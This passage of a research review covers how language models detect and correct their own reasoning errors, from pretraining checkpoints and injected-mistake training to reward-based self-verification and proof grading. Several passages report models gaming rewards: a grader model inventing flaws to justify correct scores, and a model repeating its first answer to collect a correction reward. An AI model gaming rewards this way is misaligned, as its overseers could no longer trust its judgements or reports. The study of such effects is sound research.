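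The test on a checkpoint's own errors used its wrong attempt as the misleading material, again followed by "Wait,". One question asked how early Toby will be if he has 60 minutes, needs 10 to reach the airport and must first finish a book. A 13-billion-parameter checkpoint had worked out that the book takes 30 minutes and given 30 as its answer. After "Wait," it wrote that it had left out the journey, subtracted 10 and got the correct answer, 20.

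Six datasets and 40 checkpoints gave 240 pairs to test. The checkpoint corrected at least one of the others' errors in 231 pairs, and at least one of its own in 154. On others' errors, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the computing power used for pretraining, with an average correlation of 0.76 (1 would be a perfect straight line). On the checkpoints' own errors, the correlations were weaker, ranging from 0.09 for trivia to 0.69 for one of the programming tasks.

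Part of that weakness comes from the choice of questions. To compare checkpoints fairly, the researchers kept only the questions that every checkpoint of the same size had answered incorrectly. This removed any question that the later checkpoints had learned to answer at the first attempt, so the remaining questions were unusually hard.

### What the checkpoint results can support

Correcting at least one error is a weak test, and it gets easier as the dataset grows. A checkpoint that gets 1% of questions right by chance would almost certainly correct at least one of the 7-billion-parameter models' 712 own errors on BIG-Bench Hard, but would have only about a one-third chance of doing so on the same models' 41 trivia errors. BIG-Bench Hard had the largest sets of own errors, and 35 of the 40 checkpoints corrected at least one there, compared with 21 to 28 on the other datasets. Seven of its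 27 tasks also offer only two answers, so on those tasks switching from a wrong answer always gives the right one.

The study counted any correct final answer as a success, whether or not the model mentioned an error, so a model could pass by solving the problem from scratch. The researchers therefore also used DeepSeek-V3 to identify responses that openly acknowledged a mistake. When DeepSeek-V3 reported an acknowledgement, human judges almost always agreed, but it missed between a quarter and two fifths of the acknowledgements they found.

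Checkpoints with more pretraining acknowledged their own errors more often, even where they corrected few of them. On the original school mathematics problems, pretraining compute had a correlation of 0.75 with acknowledging errors and 0.26 with reaching the right answer. The researchers suggest that detection may develop before correction. But every initial answer in these tests was wrong, so a model that had learned to object after every "Wait," would show the same rise.

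Some of the objections look like crude partial checks. In a problem about how much water was in a mixture of two drinks, the model wrongly answered 14.67 litres. After "Wait," it wrote that 14.67 is not a whole number. A quantity of water need not be whole, so the same objection would reject many correct answers.

The trigger itself is a hint. "Wait" is a correction marker, a word that often opens a correction in human writing, so a model that merely predicts text has reason to continue with an objection. To measure the effect, the researchers repeated the test on others' errors in the cleaned-up mathematics problems, once with no trigger and once with "Wait, I made a mistake". Even without a trigger, later checkpoints reached more right answers than earlier ones. The plain "Wait," gave results between the two extremes, and a simple formula described them:

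*accuracy with "Wait," = e × accuracy with "Wait, I made a mistake" + (1 − e) × accuracy with no trigger*

Here *e* is the share of responses that acknowledge an error, and the last term counts only right answers that mention no error. If *e* is 0.5, the result lies halfway between the extremes. So a checkpoint did about as well after acknowledging an error as when the text stated outright that there was one. The word "Wait," helped little when the response acknowledged no error.

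Without such a hint, pretrained models seldom reconsider their own work. *From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen2.5-1.5B did so in only 0.6% of its answers to a set of mathematics problems. When the researchers gave it reasoning by a fine-tuned version of the same model, cut off just before the word "wait", it began to reconsider in 18.6% of cases. The preceding text can therefore prompt reconsideration without the word "wait". But a model can reconsider without having detected an error, since the fine-tuned model often wrote "wait" before rechecking a correct result.

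OLMo-2 also tended to follow faulty reasoning when nothing interrupted it. After a damaged solution to one of the mathematics problems, the checkpoints assigned a higher probability to the resulting wrong answer than to the right one. The gap narrowed during pretraining and almost disappeared in some of the largest checkpoints.

Both accounts predict this kind of progress, because training on more text exposes a model to more corrections and also makes it better at arithmetic, programming and trivia. The OLMo-2 checkpoints differ in size and in how much text they were trained on, but nobody varied the share of corrections in that text, so it is unclear from these checkpoints which kind of learning produced the growth.

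## Training on mistakes followed by corrections

Researchers cannot easily vary the number of corrections in a web-scale training set, but they can in artificial tasks where they control every mistake. Two such studies reached different results. In 2024, Ye and colleagues trained small models from scratch on school mathematics with added mistakes and corrections, and the models solved many more problems. In December 2025, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned existing models on multiplication and Sudoku in much the same way. Those models learned to flag the added mistakes but usually missed the mistakes that models ordinarily make.

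### A problem and its typical mistake

The program that Ye and colleagues used to generate their problems is called iGSM. In one problem, each dance studio has 17 school daypacks and each film studio has 13 messenger backpacks. The number of film studios at Central High is the sum of those two numbers. The number of school daypacks in each film studio is 12 more than the sum of its messenger backpacks and Central High's film studios. How many backpacks does Central High have? (The full problem also describes a second school, which the solution does not need.)

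To keep the arithmetic easy, all numbers wrap round at 23, so 30 becomes 7.

| Step | Quantity | Steps it depends on | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | School daypacks in each dance studio | none | 17 |
| 2 | Messenger backpacks in each film studio | none | 13 |
| 3 | Film studios at Central High | 1 and 2 | 17 + 13 = 30, which becomes 7 |
| 4 | School daypacks in each film studio | 2 and 3 | 12 + 13 + 7 = 32, which becomes 9 |
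| 5 | All backpacks in each film studio | 2 and 4 | 13 + 9 = 22 |
| 6 | All backpacks at Central High | 3 and 5 | 7 × 22 = 154, which becomes 16 |

The typical mistake is naming a quantity too early. For example, a model might begin its solution with "Define Central High's Film Studio as" before writing down either of the numbers it needs. It cannot delete those words, so it has to invent a value or find a way to retract the step.

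The main models were small transformers with 12 layers. For the medium-difficulty set, the researchers trained them on problems that take up to 15 operations to solve and tested them on problems that take up to 23. Medium problems have at least 7 billion solution templates, and none of the test templates appeared in the training data, so the models could not succeed by memorising. A model trained only on correct solutions solved 99% of the problems with 15 operations and 78% of those with 23.

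### The sign of a mistake in a model trained on correct solutions

The readiness probe mentioned earlier is linear. To use it, Ye and colleagues cut a solution off at the end of a sentence, add the name of a quantity, and read the hidden state in the last layer. They also train a small adjustment to the embedding layer, because the model wasn't trained on input in this form. The same procedure does much worse on an untrained network, so most of the information must come from what the model learned.

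The probe is 99% accurate overall but succeeds on only about 60% of the model's own mistakes. The overall figure is higher because most of the quantities the probe judges are ones the model would never have got wrong. If 667 of 100,000 judgements concerned the model's mistakes, missing 194 of those mistakes would lower the probe's overall accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

The 100,000 is invented, but the other two numbers come from an earlier paper by Ye and colleagues. On one set of medium problems with 23 operations, the probe detected 473 of 667 mistakes, or 71%. Across all the harder test sets, its success rate ranged from 57% to 77%.

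If the probe's errors were unrelated to the model's, the probe would have caught about 99% of the mistakes too. The drop suggests that whatever causes the model's mistakes often causes the probe's errors as well. Based on these counts, the earlier paper attributed the model's mistakes to a hidden state that encodes the quantity as ready when it is not. The later paper, by the same researchers, emphasised the mistakes that the probe did catch and called this signal "regret". The two readings are compatible because they describe different mistakes. False alarms are also rare, so a "not ready" result from the probe is probably right.

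The probe's results support the explanation that the model checks its work, but only for the mistakes the probe catches. Because the probe learned from labelled examples, its results cannot show that the model used the information the probe detects to judge its work.

### What a detector can do without correction data

Ye and colleagues then used the probe to make the model retry sentences. If the probe indicated after a sentence that the quantity had not been ready, the program returned to the end of the previous sentence and had the model try again, choosing its words partly at random. It allowed up to ten retries per solution. On the hardest medium problems, accuracy rose from 77.7% to 80.1%, compared with 79.1% for an ordinary search that kept the 32 most promising partial solutions at each point.

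Some of the shortfall came from mistakes the probe missed. When the researchers replaced the probe with a perfect detector, accuracy reached 85.1% with ten retries and 87.0% with fifty. Retrying can fail even with perfect detection, because each retry draws on the same probabilities that favoured the mistake and the model may make it again. Detection may be the main obstacle in many tasks, but in this one the model also needed a better way of continuing after a mistake.

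### Adding mistakes and a marker

To teach the model to correct itself, Ye and colleagues added mistakes and corrections to the training data. At the start of each sentence, with a fixed probability, they inserted the name of a quantity that could not be computed yet, then a special token meaning "go back", then the correct sentence. In the backpack problem, the solution might start on the school daypacks in each film studio right after step 1, stop with the "go back" token, and continue with the messenger backpacks.

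The program could insert several mistakes in a row. If the probability of each insertion is *r*, then:

*average number of mistakes before each correct step = r + r² + r³ + … = r / (1 − r)*

At a rate of 0.2, there is one mistake for every four correct steps, and at 0.5 there is one for every correct step. The researchers trained every model on the same number of tokens, so training data with more mistakes contained fewer problems.

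The table shows accuracy on medium problems with 23 operations, where the question comes after the description. "Masked" means that training ignored the model's predictions of the wrong names, so the model was not trained to produce them.

| Training and method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct solutions only | 77.7% |
| Correct solutions only, with the probe and retries | 80.1% |
| Correct solutions only, with a perfect detector and up to 50 retries | 87.0% |
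| Mistakes and corrections from the start, rate 0.2 | 91.6% |
| Mistakes and corrections from the start, rate 0.5 | 93.6% |
| Mistakes and corrections from the start, rate 0.5, masked | 94.8% |

When the question came first, accuracy rose from 78.3% to 94.5% at a rate of 0.5 without masking.

A model can train on this many mistakes without learning to make them because the inserted mistakes are random. Suppose two quantities are ready and eight are not. At an error rate of 0.5, each ready quantity comes next 25% of the time, and each of the others about 6%. A model that picks the most probable quantity will therefore pick a correct one.

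This protection disappears when the mistakes are predictable. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, trained small models from scratch on records of a search program's work, including its dead ends. On CountDown, the number puzzle from Gandhi and colleagues' experiments, the trained model took more wrong turns on the problems where the program had taken more, so correction data can teach a model to repeat mistakes as well as recover from them. A model trained only on correct solutions usually found the answer within ten separate attempts. With equal computing power, the model trained on dead ends did worse than the one trained on correct solutions on CountDown, but better on Sudoku.

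### Where the gain in accuracy comes from

The "back" token might help the model detect a wrong quantity after naming it and take it back. It might also help the model make fewer mistakes in the first place, because each "back" token in the training data marks a particular quantity as not ready. Training only on correct solutions doesn't provide that information directly.

The number of retries is not enough to determine whether retrying accounts for the gain in accuracy. At a rate of 0.2, the model used the "back" token fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, even on long problems. Accuracy rose by 14 percentage points, so even this few retries could account for the whole gain if most of them came where they were needed. The model retried more often on the problems it still got wrong.

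Ye and colleagues also tried mistakes that were easier to produce. Their program took a quantity from a later sentence of the solution and inserted it early, without checking whether it could already be computed, so some of the inserted steps were valid. At a mistake rate of 0.2, accuracy reached 91.0%, almost as high as with genuine mistakes. At 0.5 it fell to 61.1%, well below the accuracy of the model trained on correct solutions.

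A likely explanation is that a model trained on many false corrections learns to reject good steps too. This fits the pattern account, in which a model learns to flag what its training text flags. The iGSM results therefore give some support to both accounts. A model can learn the rule about readiness from correct solutions, while correction data teaches it, sometimes badly, when to say that something is wrong.

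### Adding correction after training

Most people who adapt a model start from one that somebody else trained. To imitate this, Ye and colleagues took the model trained on correct solutions and fine-tuned it on mistakes and corrections. They used low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The "rank" sets the size of the addition.

Low-rank fine-tuning on mistakes followed by corrections barely helped. With mistakes at a rate of 0.2, accuracy on the hardest medium problems ranged from 63.3% at the smallest rank to 79.3% at best, compared with 77.7% before fine-tuning. By contrast, a rank-8 adjustment to a single layer had been enough to train the probe to detect mistakes. Ye and colleagues suggest that a model has to reorganise its computation to find another way forward after a mistake, and that a small adjustment cannot do this.

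When they instead continued to train all the weights on the same kind of data, accuracy rose to 88.3%, so correction data doesn't have to be present from the start. But this took as many additional tokens as the original training, and it worked no better than using all those tokens for correction data from the start.

Raczkowska, Belluzzo and colleagues (2025), in *RetrySQL*, found something similar in a more practical task, turning questions into database queries. They continued training all the weights of OpenCoder, a code model with 1.5 billion parameters, on about 9,000 examples. Each example included reasoning steps, some of which appeared too early and were followed by a "back" token. The best version produced correct queries for 58.7% of the test questions, compared with 54.7% after training on correct steps alone.

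Low-rank fine-tuning on the same corrections scored between 11.7% and 50.1%. Raczkowska and colleagues conclude that this method cannot teach self-correction. But they compared it with full training on correct steps and reported no low-rank run on correct steps, so the low scores may mean only that low-rank fine-tuning was a poor way to learn the whole task.

In *Project Aletheia*, Dixit, Liang and Telang (2026) claim success with low-rank fine-tuning in a smaller experiment. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 496 solutions to logic puzzles, in which another model had marked conflicts and revised its choices. The fine-tuned model marked a conflict and backtracked on 2 of 40 new puzzles. A control model, trained on the same solutions with the conflicts removed, did so on none.

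Two backtracks in 80 answers are very weak evidence. If they fell at random among the answers, both would come from the trained model about a quarter of the time. The test also required a conflict marker that the control model had never seen. The trained model has learned what a correction looks like, but in the example that the paper prints, it replaces one error with another. It sets a variable to false to satisfy the first constraint, detects a conflict with the second, and then sets the variable to true, which breaks the first.

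### Injecting errors into multiplication and Sudoku

Wu and colleagues borrowed their method from self-driving research. A driving model trained only on good driving can drift towards the edge of the lane because it has never learned to recover. Researchers fixed this by randomly shifting the camera view during training and teaching the model to steer back. Wu and colleagues asked whether the same approach could teach language models to correct their reasoning without reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of computation.

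The researchers fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. One task was multiplying two four-digit numbers in steps. For 1234 × 5678, the solution multiplies 1234 by each digit of 5678 and adds the results. One of the additions is 9872 + 86380 = 96252. The researchers' program could replace 96252 with a wrong answer, follow it with "Ah! I made a mistake", and then give the correct step.

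They chose six types of error after looking at the mistakes that fine-tuned models actually made. The table gives the share of each type among the errors injected into additions. (The first example is theirs; the others are invented.)

| Type of error | Example in place of 96252 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Carry added or left out | 106252 | 50% |
| Answer off by up to 10 | 96259 | 2.5% |
| Answer off by up to 100 | 96210 | 2.5% |
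| One digit replaced by any other | 96752 | 12.5% |
| One digit replaced by a close one | 96352 | 12.5% |
| Two neighbouring digits replaced | 98152 | 20% |

The other task was 4 × 4 Sudoku. The model had to fill only cells where a single number was possible. Half of the injected errors were invalid moves, and the other half filled cells where more than one number was still possible.

Four fifths of the training solutions were entirely correct, and the rest contained one to four errors. The researchers excluded the incorrect steps from the training loss, but the model could still attend to them when predicting later text. It therefore learned to point out and correct errors without learning to make them.

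For the main test, Wu and colleagues took ordinary mistakes from a second copy of each model, fine-tuned only on correct solutions. They cut off the copy's solution just after its first error and had the model trained on corrections continue it. That model passed if it flagged a mistake in the next step. The error was not strictly its own, but both models were fine-tuned from the same original model on the same task.

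On Sudoku, Qwen flagged 94% of injected errors and 8% of ordinary ones. On multiplication, Gemma's rate fell from 83% to 20%. Qwen did best on multiplication, where it flagged all the injected errors and 78% of the ordinary ones. Even there, it corrected only 40% of the ordinary errors, compared with 99% of the injected ones. In a quarter of the cases it failed to correct, it repeated the original wrong step.

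Overall accuracy changed little. On multiplication, error training added less than 5 percentage points for any model. On Sudoku, it added about 10 points for Qwen and Llama and nothing for Gemma. Because Qwen flagged so few ordinary errors on Sudoku, its gain there suggests that training on corrections can raise accuracy by some means other than the model correcting itself. The much larger gains on iGSM may therefore not come entirely from self-correction either.

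### How well the injected errors matched the real ones

The injected errors closely matched the models' own, which weakens the objection that they were unrealistic. As reported earlier, 99% of Gemma's errors appeared among 10,000 injected versions of the same step. In 100 faulty solutions from each twin, the figure was 95.3% for Qwen and 96.0% for Llama.

Coverage is a weak test of how well the program's errors match the model's, because an error that the program produces only three times in 10,000 would very probably appear at least once and so count as covered. The researchers also measured how often the program produced each error. It produced the model's exact error more than 15% of the time for about 70% of Qwen's errors but only about 30% of Gemma's. Qwen was also much better at flagging ordinary errors in multiplication, so a closer match between the program's errors and the model's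 may help, although two models are too few to establish this.

The researchers made these measurements only for multiplication, so we don't know how well the injected errors matched the real ones on Sudoku, which had the steepest fall, from 94% to 8%.

Even if the inserted wrong answers had matched the model's own exactly, they would still have occurred in different places. The program put errors at random places, including easy steps that the model would almost never get wrong, whereas a model's own errors depend on context and cluster at the steps that are hard for it. Wu and colleagues consider this difference the main reason for the failure. They also tried more elaborate ways of choosing where to put errors, which didn't improve the results, but these may not have resembled the model's own weak points either.

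### Why the results differ

Wu and colleagues counted how often a model flagged an ordinary mistake, while Ye and colleagues reported final accuracy and the number of retries. The best way to compare them would be to cut off solutions after an ordinary mistake and count how often the iGSM models trained on corrections produce the "back" token. Without that count, we can't rule out that these models are worse at detecting their own mistakes than their accuracy suggests.

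The amount of training also differed. Ye and colleagues' models saw corrections either throughout their original training or in further training that lasted just as long. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned for 10,000 steps of four solutions each, and four fifths of those solutions contained no errors. But *RetrySQL* reported a modest gain from training on about 9,000 examples, so short training can sometimes help. The timing of training may matter less than whether it changes all the weights and whether the task offers an easy check.

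Checking for mistakes in iGSM is very different from checking arithmetic. Every mistake inserted in iGSM breaks the same rule, which the model already has to follow to solve problems. To detect one, the model needs to know which quantities the named quantity depends on and whether they are already in the text, but it does not need to know the right next step. To detect that 9872 + 86380 is not 106252, a model usually has to redo the addition, and it may make an error in the same place.

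Sudoku may not be a counterexample, although Wu and colleagues chose it as a task where checking is easy. Half of the injected errors broke no rule of the game, and to detect those a model has to work out every number that could go in the cell, which is nearly the same work as choosing the move. If the models' ordinary errors were mostly of this kind, they were not easy to check.

This suggests an explanation that fits the checking account. Suppose a model flags a step when it would have given a different answer. Even if it had learned to check every step, it would catch errors injected at easy steps but miss ordinary errors, because it would have given the same wrong answers. A pattern account could also explain the missed errors if the model had learned what injected errors look like in their usual surroundings, but it would have to explain why near-identical errors elsewhere go unflagged.

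Neither explanation easily accounts for the cases in which Qwen flagged a mistake and then wrote the same wrong step again. If it flagged the step because the step differed from its own answer, its next attempt should have been different, unless it was copying what it had just written. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned separate mechanisms for computing a step and verifying it, without learning to use the verification result to change the computation, but they did not look inside the models to test this.

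### Training on corrections of real mistakes

If context is the problem, the natural remedy is to train on mistakes from real attempts. *LogicTrack* (2026) describes training data that keeps the usual sequence of wrong step, "backtrack" token and correct step, but takes the wrong steps from reasoning traces in which a verifier rejected them.

Training on realistic mistakes may not be enough to teach models to recover from errors. In a pilot reported in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on verified corrections. The models became better at predicting the corrections, but none of the training variants made them better at recovering when they had to continue from a faulty partial solution. Larger amounts of correction data could also reduce their accuracy more broadly. The study's standard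 training method updates only low-rank additions to the models' weights, so the failure to improve recovery could reflect the same limit that Ye and colleagues found.

The same study also suggests, as Li's figures did, that models can recover from a mistake without detecting it. Qiu and Agarwal gave Qwen3 models partial solutions that contained an error, together with a correct worked solution to the problem. The models went on to a valid solution in 75% to 89% of attempts. In a separate test, when the researchers asked whether a partial solution was correct so far, the models flagged only 13% to 26% of the faulty ones, even with the worked solution in front of them. (Replies that the program could not interpret counted as failures, which lowers these figures somewhat.)

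## Training on a model's own mistakes with rewards

Wu and colleagues found that training on injected errors mostly teaches a model to flag injected errors. Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the model learns from its own output. The model attempts a problem several times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The grader is often a short program that compares the final answer with a stored one, so nobody has to point out mistakes.

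Developers train current reasoning models this way, which makes it harder to choose between the two accounts. A model that rejects its own sum may have learned to do so from human corrections, from correct sums, or from rewards for its own attempts. Some developers also reward the checking itself. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training phase in which the model judges its own recent attempts. This phase starts when the model stops getting better at solving problems.

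### Rewarding a better second attempt

An earlier method, SCoRe, rewards a model for correcting its own mistakes. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solve mathematics problems, then told it there might be an error and asked it to try again. They gave the same instruction whether the first answer was right or wrong.

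| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Imitating pairs of a wrong and a right answer | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus pairs of two right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

(All figures are shares of all the problems.)

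Training by imitation helped little. As it continued, the model got better at repairing a fixed set of old first attempts but worse at repairing its new ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning also fell short, because the model could earn the reward without learning to repair its answers. It learned instead to give a better first answer and then repeat it.

SCoRe makes repeating less attractive. In its first stage, only the second attempt earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first attempts close to those of the original model. In the second stage both attempts count, and the second also earns a bonus:

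*bonus = α × (score of the second attempt − score of the first)*

Here α is a positive constant, ideally above 1. The bonus is negative when the model spoils a right answer.

The second attempt lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before SCoRe training and raised it by 4.4 points afterward. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. The model therefore mainly learned to leave right answers alone. This could reflect better error detection, but a model can also achieve it by never changing its answers, as the third row of the table shows. SCoRe's model still corrected about 15% of its wrong answers, though it could have done this by solving the problems again.

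### Rewarding the judgement itself

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, rewarded detection directly. They trained three Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems for 1,000 rounds, each of which went as follows:

1. The model attempts 128 problems, eight times each.
2. A program compares each final answer with the stored one and labels it right or wrong.
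3. The researchers discard malformed and overlong attempts, along with any problem that the model got wrong all eight times. From the rest they choose 128 answers to a variety of problems, half of them right and half wrong.
4. The model receives a problem with its own answer and judges whether the answer is correct. It does this eight times for each answer.
5. A judgement earns a reward if it matches the program's label. Solving the problem earns nothing.

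Training then compares the eight judgements of the same answer with each other:

*advantage = (reward − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight*

Suppose six judgements reject the answer "5 + 8 = 16" and two accept it. A correct judgement earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each rejection has an advantage of about 0.58 and each acceptance about −1.73. Training makes the text that led to the rejections more likely and the text that led to the acceptances less likely. A model that rejected everything would earn only half of the rewards, because half of the answers are right.

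For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained the same models only to solve problems. They then tested how accurately all the versions judged solutions by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

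Training the smallest model to solve problems barely improved its judgement, even of its own answers. But in the largest model the two kinds of training worked almost equally well, so the difference may not hold for bigger models. These results are overall accuracies, which don't separate missed errors from false alarms.

Other studies found mixed results. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen3-4B could label every step of a proof correctly. It succeeded on 48.2% of proofs before reinforcement learning on solving problems and 48.3% after. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports that models got better at judging their own final answers as they learned to solve problems, but could get worse at judging their full reasoning.

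Learning to judge also helped with solving. After training only on judgements, the 7-billion-parameter model solved an average of 38.4% of problems across six sets, compared with 38.9% after training only on solutions, and used about a quarter as much text. This fits the idea that the model learns to check answers. To judge an answer, it may work through the problem again, which would also give it practice at solving. Learning the surface features of wrong answers seems less likely to have the same benefit.

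### Rewarding accurate grades for proofs

A proof has no final answer that a program can check, so Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained one model to grade proofs and used its grades as rewards for a second model that wrote proofs. Mathematicians had scored an initial set of model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The grader received a higher reward the closer its scores were to the mathematicians' scores.

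When the proof writer had to assess its own proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even where the grader easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues then rewarded the assessment too:

*reward = 0.76 × grader's score + 0.24 × (1 − gap between the writer's score and the grader's) × quality of the writer's analysis*

The last factor, from 0 to 1, measures whether the faults the writer lists are real and justify its score. A fatally flawed proof receives no reward if the writer scores it 1, and up to 0.24 if the writer scores it 0 and explains why. For a proof with minor errors, the total reward is at most 0.62 if the writer assesses it accurately and at most 0.50 if the writer claims it is perfect. Only a correct proof with an accurate assessment can receive the full reward of 1.

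After this training, the model typically identified the real flaws in its proofs of problems it had not fully solved. When it used its own scores to choose the best of 32 proofs, its choices were also much better than average. But the grader that judged these choices was the one whose scores the model had learned to match.

Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, largely kept the earlier design when they trained a version of Nemotron 3 Ultra, but they dropped the reward for self-assessment. Their system still scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. It did rely heavily on checking. Two versions of the model judged every proof, and one of them had trained on 236,360 examples of proof checking written by another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

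### Whether rewards create checking or amplify it

A reward for right final answers encourages checking only if checking makes the answers better. Suppose that an attempt is right with probability *p*, and that the model tries again after a share *w* of its wrong answers and a share *c* of its right ones. If new attempts are as accurate as first ones, then:

*gain in accuracy from one round of retries = p × (1 − p) × (w − c)*

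Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, on first attempts and retries alike, and it retries after 50% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Retrying then raises its accuracy by almost 10 percentage points. A model that retries equally often after right and wrong answers gains nothing, so the reward favours retries that depend on detecting errors.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, also distinguish writing an answer from deciding whether to keep it. In their arithmetic experiments, reinforcement learning improved the decisions more than the answers. They argue that supervised training teaches models to produce phrases such as "Let me recheck" without improving their decisions. These findings could be consistent with the flat results for models trained to solve problems, because a model could learn when to retry within a solution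 without learning to judge a finished answer on request.

However, a reward can strengthen only what the model already does at least occasionally. In the CountDown experiments by Gandhi and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B rarely checked its work or backtracked, and it reached only about 30% accuracy after reinforcement learning, half of what Qwen-2.5-3B reached.

To test whether these habits caused the difference, the researchers fine-tuned Llama before reinforcement learning on puzzle solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display particular behaviours. When the solutions included backtracking, reinforcement learning brought Llama up to Qwen's level. Llama stayed at 30% to 35% when the solutions contained empty reasoning or placeholder text of the same length, so longer responses alone did not help.

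As reported earlier, examples with wrong answers worked just as well as those with correct answers, so Llama needed to learn only the habit of checking from them. When the examples showed several habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened the habits of setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. The examples don't have to come from a stronger model. *SkillFactory* describes a method that builds them by rearranging the model's own responses.

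Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait", a visible part of the habit, through the training of many open models. In 18 cases of reinforcement learning on models that almost never used the word, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" remained almost absent in 17 of them. One of these 17 models improved from 10.8% to 91.4% accuracy and wrote the word four times in 2.4 million tokens. By contrast, 13 of 14 models learned to use it from fine-tuning on reasoning traces.

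In OLMo-3, "wait" became common in a late stage of pretraining that included such traces. Reinforcement learning then raised its frequency from about 5 to 13 uses per thousand tokens. This is strong evidence that rewards make the word more common, but a model can check its work without using it. Gandhi and colleagues found that later in training, Qwen stopped describing its checks and tried one combination after another.

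Kou and colleagues also tested whether correction markers signal errors by giving models partial solutions with and without an injected arithmetic error and recording whether a marker appeared in the next two sentences. Reinforcement learning made OLMo-3's markers better at distinguishing errors from correct steps, but it also made the model more likely to use them overall. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) found that when reasoning models recheck a result, they overwhelmingly confirm it. The number of checks is therefore a poor measure of error detection.

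Rewards seem to strengthen a habit of checking that models learned in earlier training. They can also make the judgements more accurate, as they did for Chen and colleagues' smallest model.

### Learning what the grader accepts

A model trained with rewards could learn what its grader tends to reject without learning what is wrong. This would be the pattern account again, with the grader as the corrector. The risk is smallest when the grader is a program that checks final answers, because its verdicts on them are nearly always correct. But it also accepts right answers reached by faulty reasoning.

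Chen and colleagues' method allows another shortcut. It balances right and wrong answers across each round but not within each problem, so a model could earn more than half of the rewards by rejecting its answers to problems that look difficult. The model would then be forecasting errors from the problem rather than detecting them in its answer. The improved scores on another model's solutions don't rule this out, since both models probably get many of the same problems wrong.

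Model graders also make mistakes. Shao and colleagues noticed that their grader could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and inventing the flaws. They trained another model to check whether the flaws were real and made its verdict part of the reward. The average quality of the grader's analyses, as measured by that same checking model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but its scores were no more accurate than before. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also uses a second model to reward both sound analysis and the right verdict. These methods still use some human judgement. Mathematicians scored Shao and colleagues' first proofs and analyses, although automatic labels replaced their scores in the last two rounds of training.

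Adding more graders does not help if they share a weakness. At the 2026 olympiad, Moshkov and colleagues' graders and an outside jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic both estimated the system's score at about 32 points. The official score was 30, and both groups had given too much credit to the same two proofs. In an earlier test, three versions of Nemotron judged another proof eight times each and gave it full marks every time. A counterexample refutes that proof's conclusion, and the outside jury gave it 0.

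Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues took their labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Claude models wrote each proof in ordinary language with a matching formal version, without seeing Lean's response. Steps before the first failure counted as correct, and the failed step and everything after it as incorrect. A second model call tried to remove cases where only the formal version was at fault. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B to label the steps, with a reward based mainly on this product for proofs that contained an error:

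*share of correct steps labelled correct × share of incorrect steps labelled incorrect*

If a proof has both kinds of step, giving every step the same label makes the product zero. After this training, the model labelled 74.7% of the test proofs perfectly, compared with 60.3% when the same model was trained equally on PRM800K, a large set of human labels for solutions to mathematics problems. But the version trained on human labels did better on ProcessBench, a test that is more lenient about true steps with missing justifications. So part of what each version learned may have been its grader's standard.

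Even Lean's labels were often wrong about the ordinary-language proofs. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review 60 steps from the two most common categories of mathematical error, and it judged 26 sound. In most of these 26 cases, the formal version had failed although the mathematics was correct. Training on such labels rewards a model for rejecting correct steps that are hard to formalise.

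## Tests that change who made the error

Some tests of error detection need no training. A researcher shows a model the same wrong statement twice, once as the user's and once as the model's own. The model needs the same knowledge to catch the error both times. Under the pattern account, its verdict should change with the apparent author, while under the checking account only the wording of the verdict should change.

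### One error, two speakers

In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025, revised 2026), Tsui ran this test on 14 open models that answer without first reasoning at length. Chat models receive text with markers that show whose turn it is. In the user version of the test, the user asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3, and the model replies. In the model version, the user only asks the question. Tsui then writes "The answer is 3." into the model's turn and lets the model continue.

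He compares the two versions with a measure he calls the blind spot:

*blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's / accuracy when the error is the user's)*

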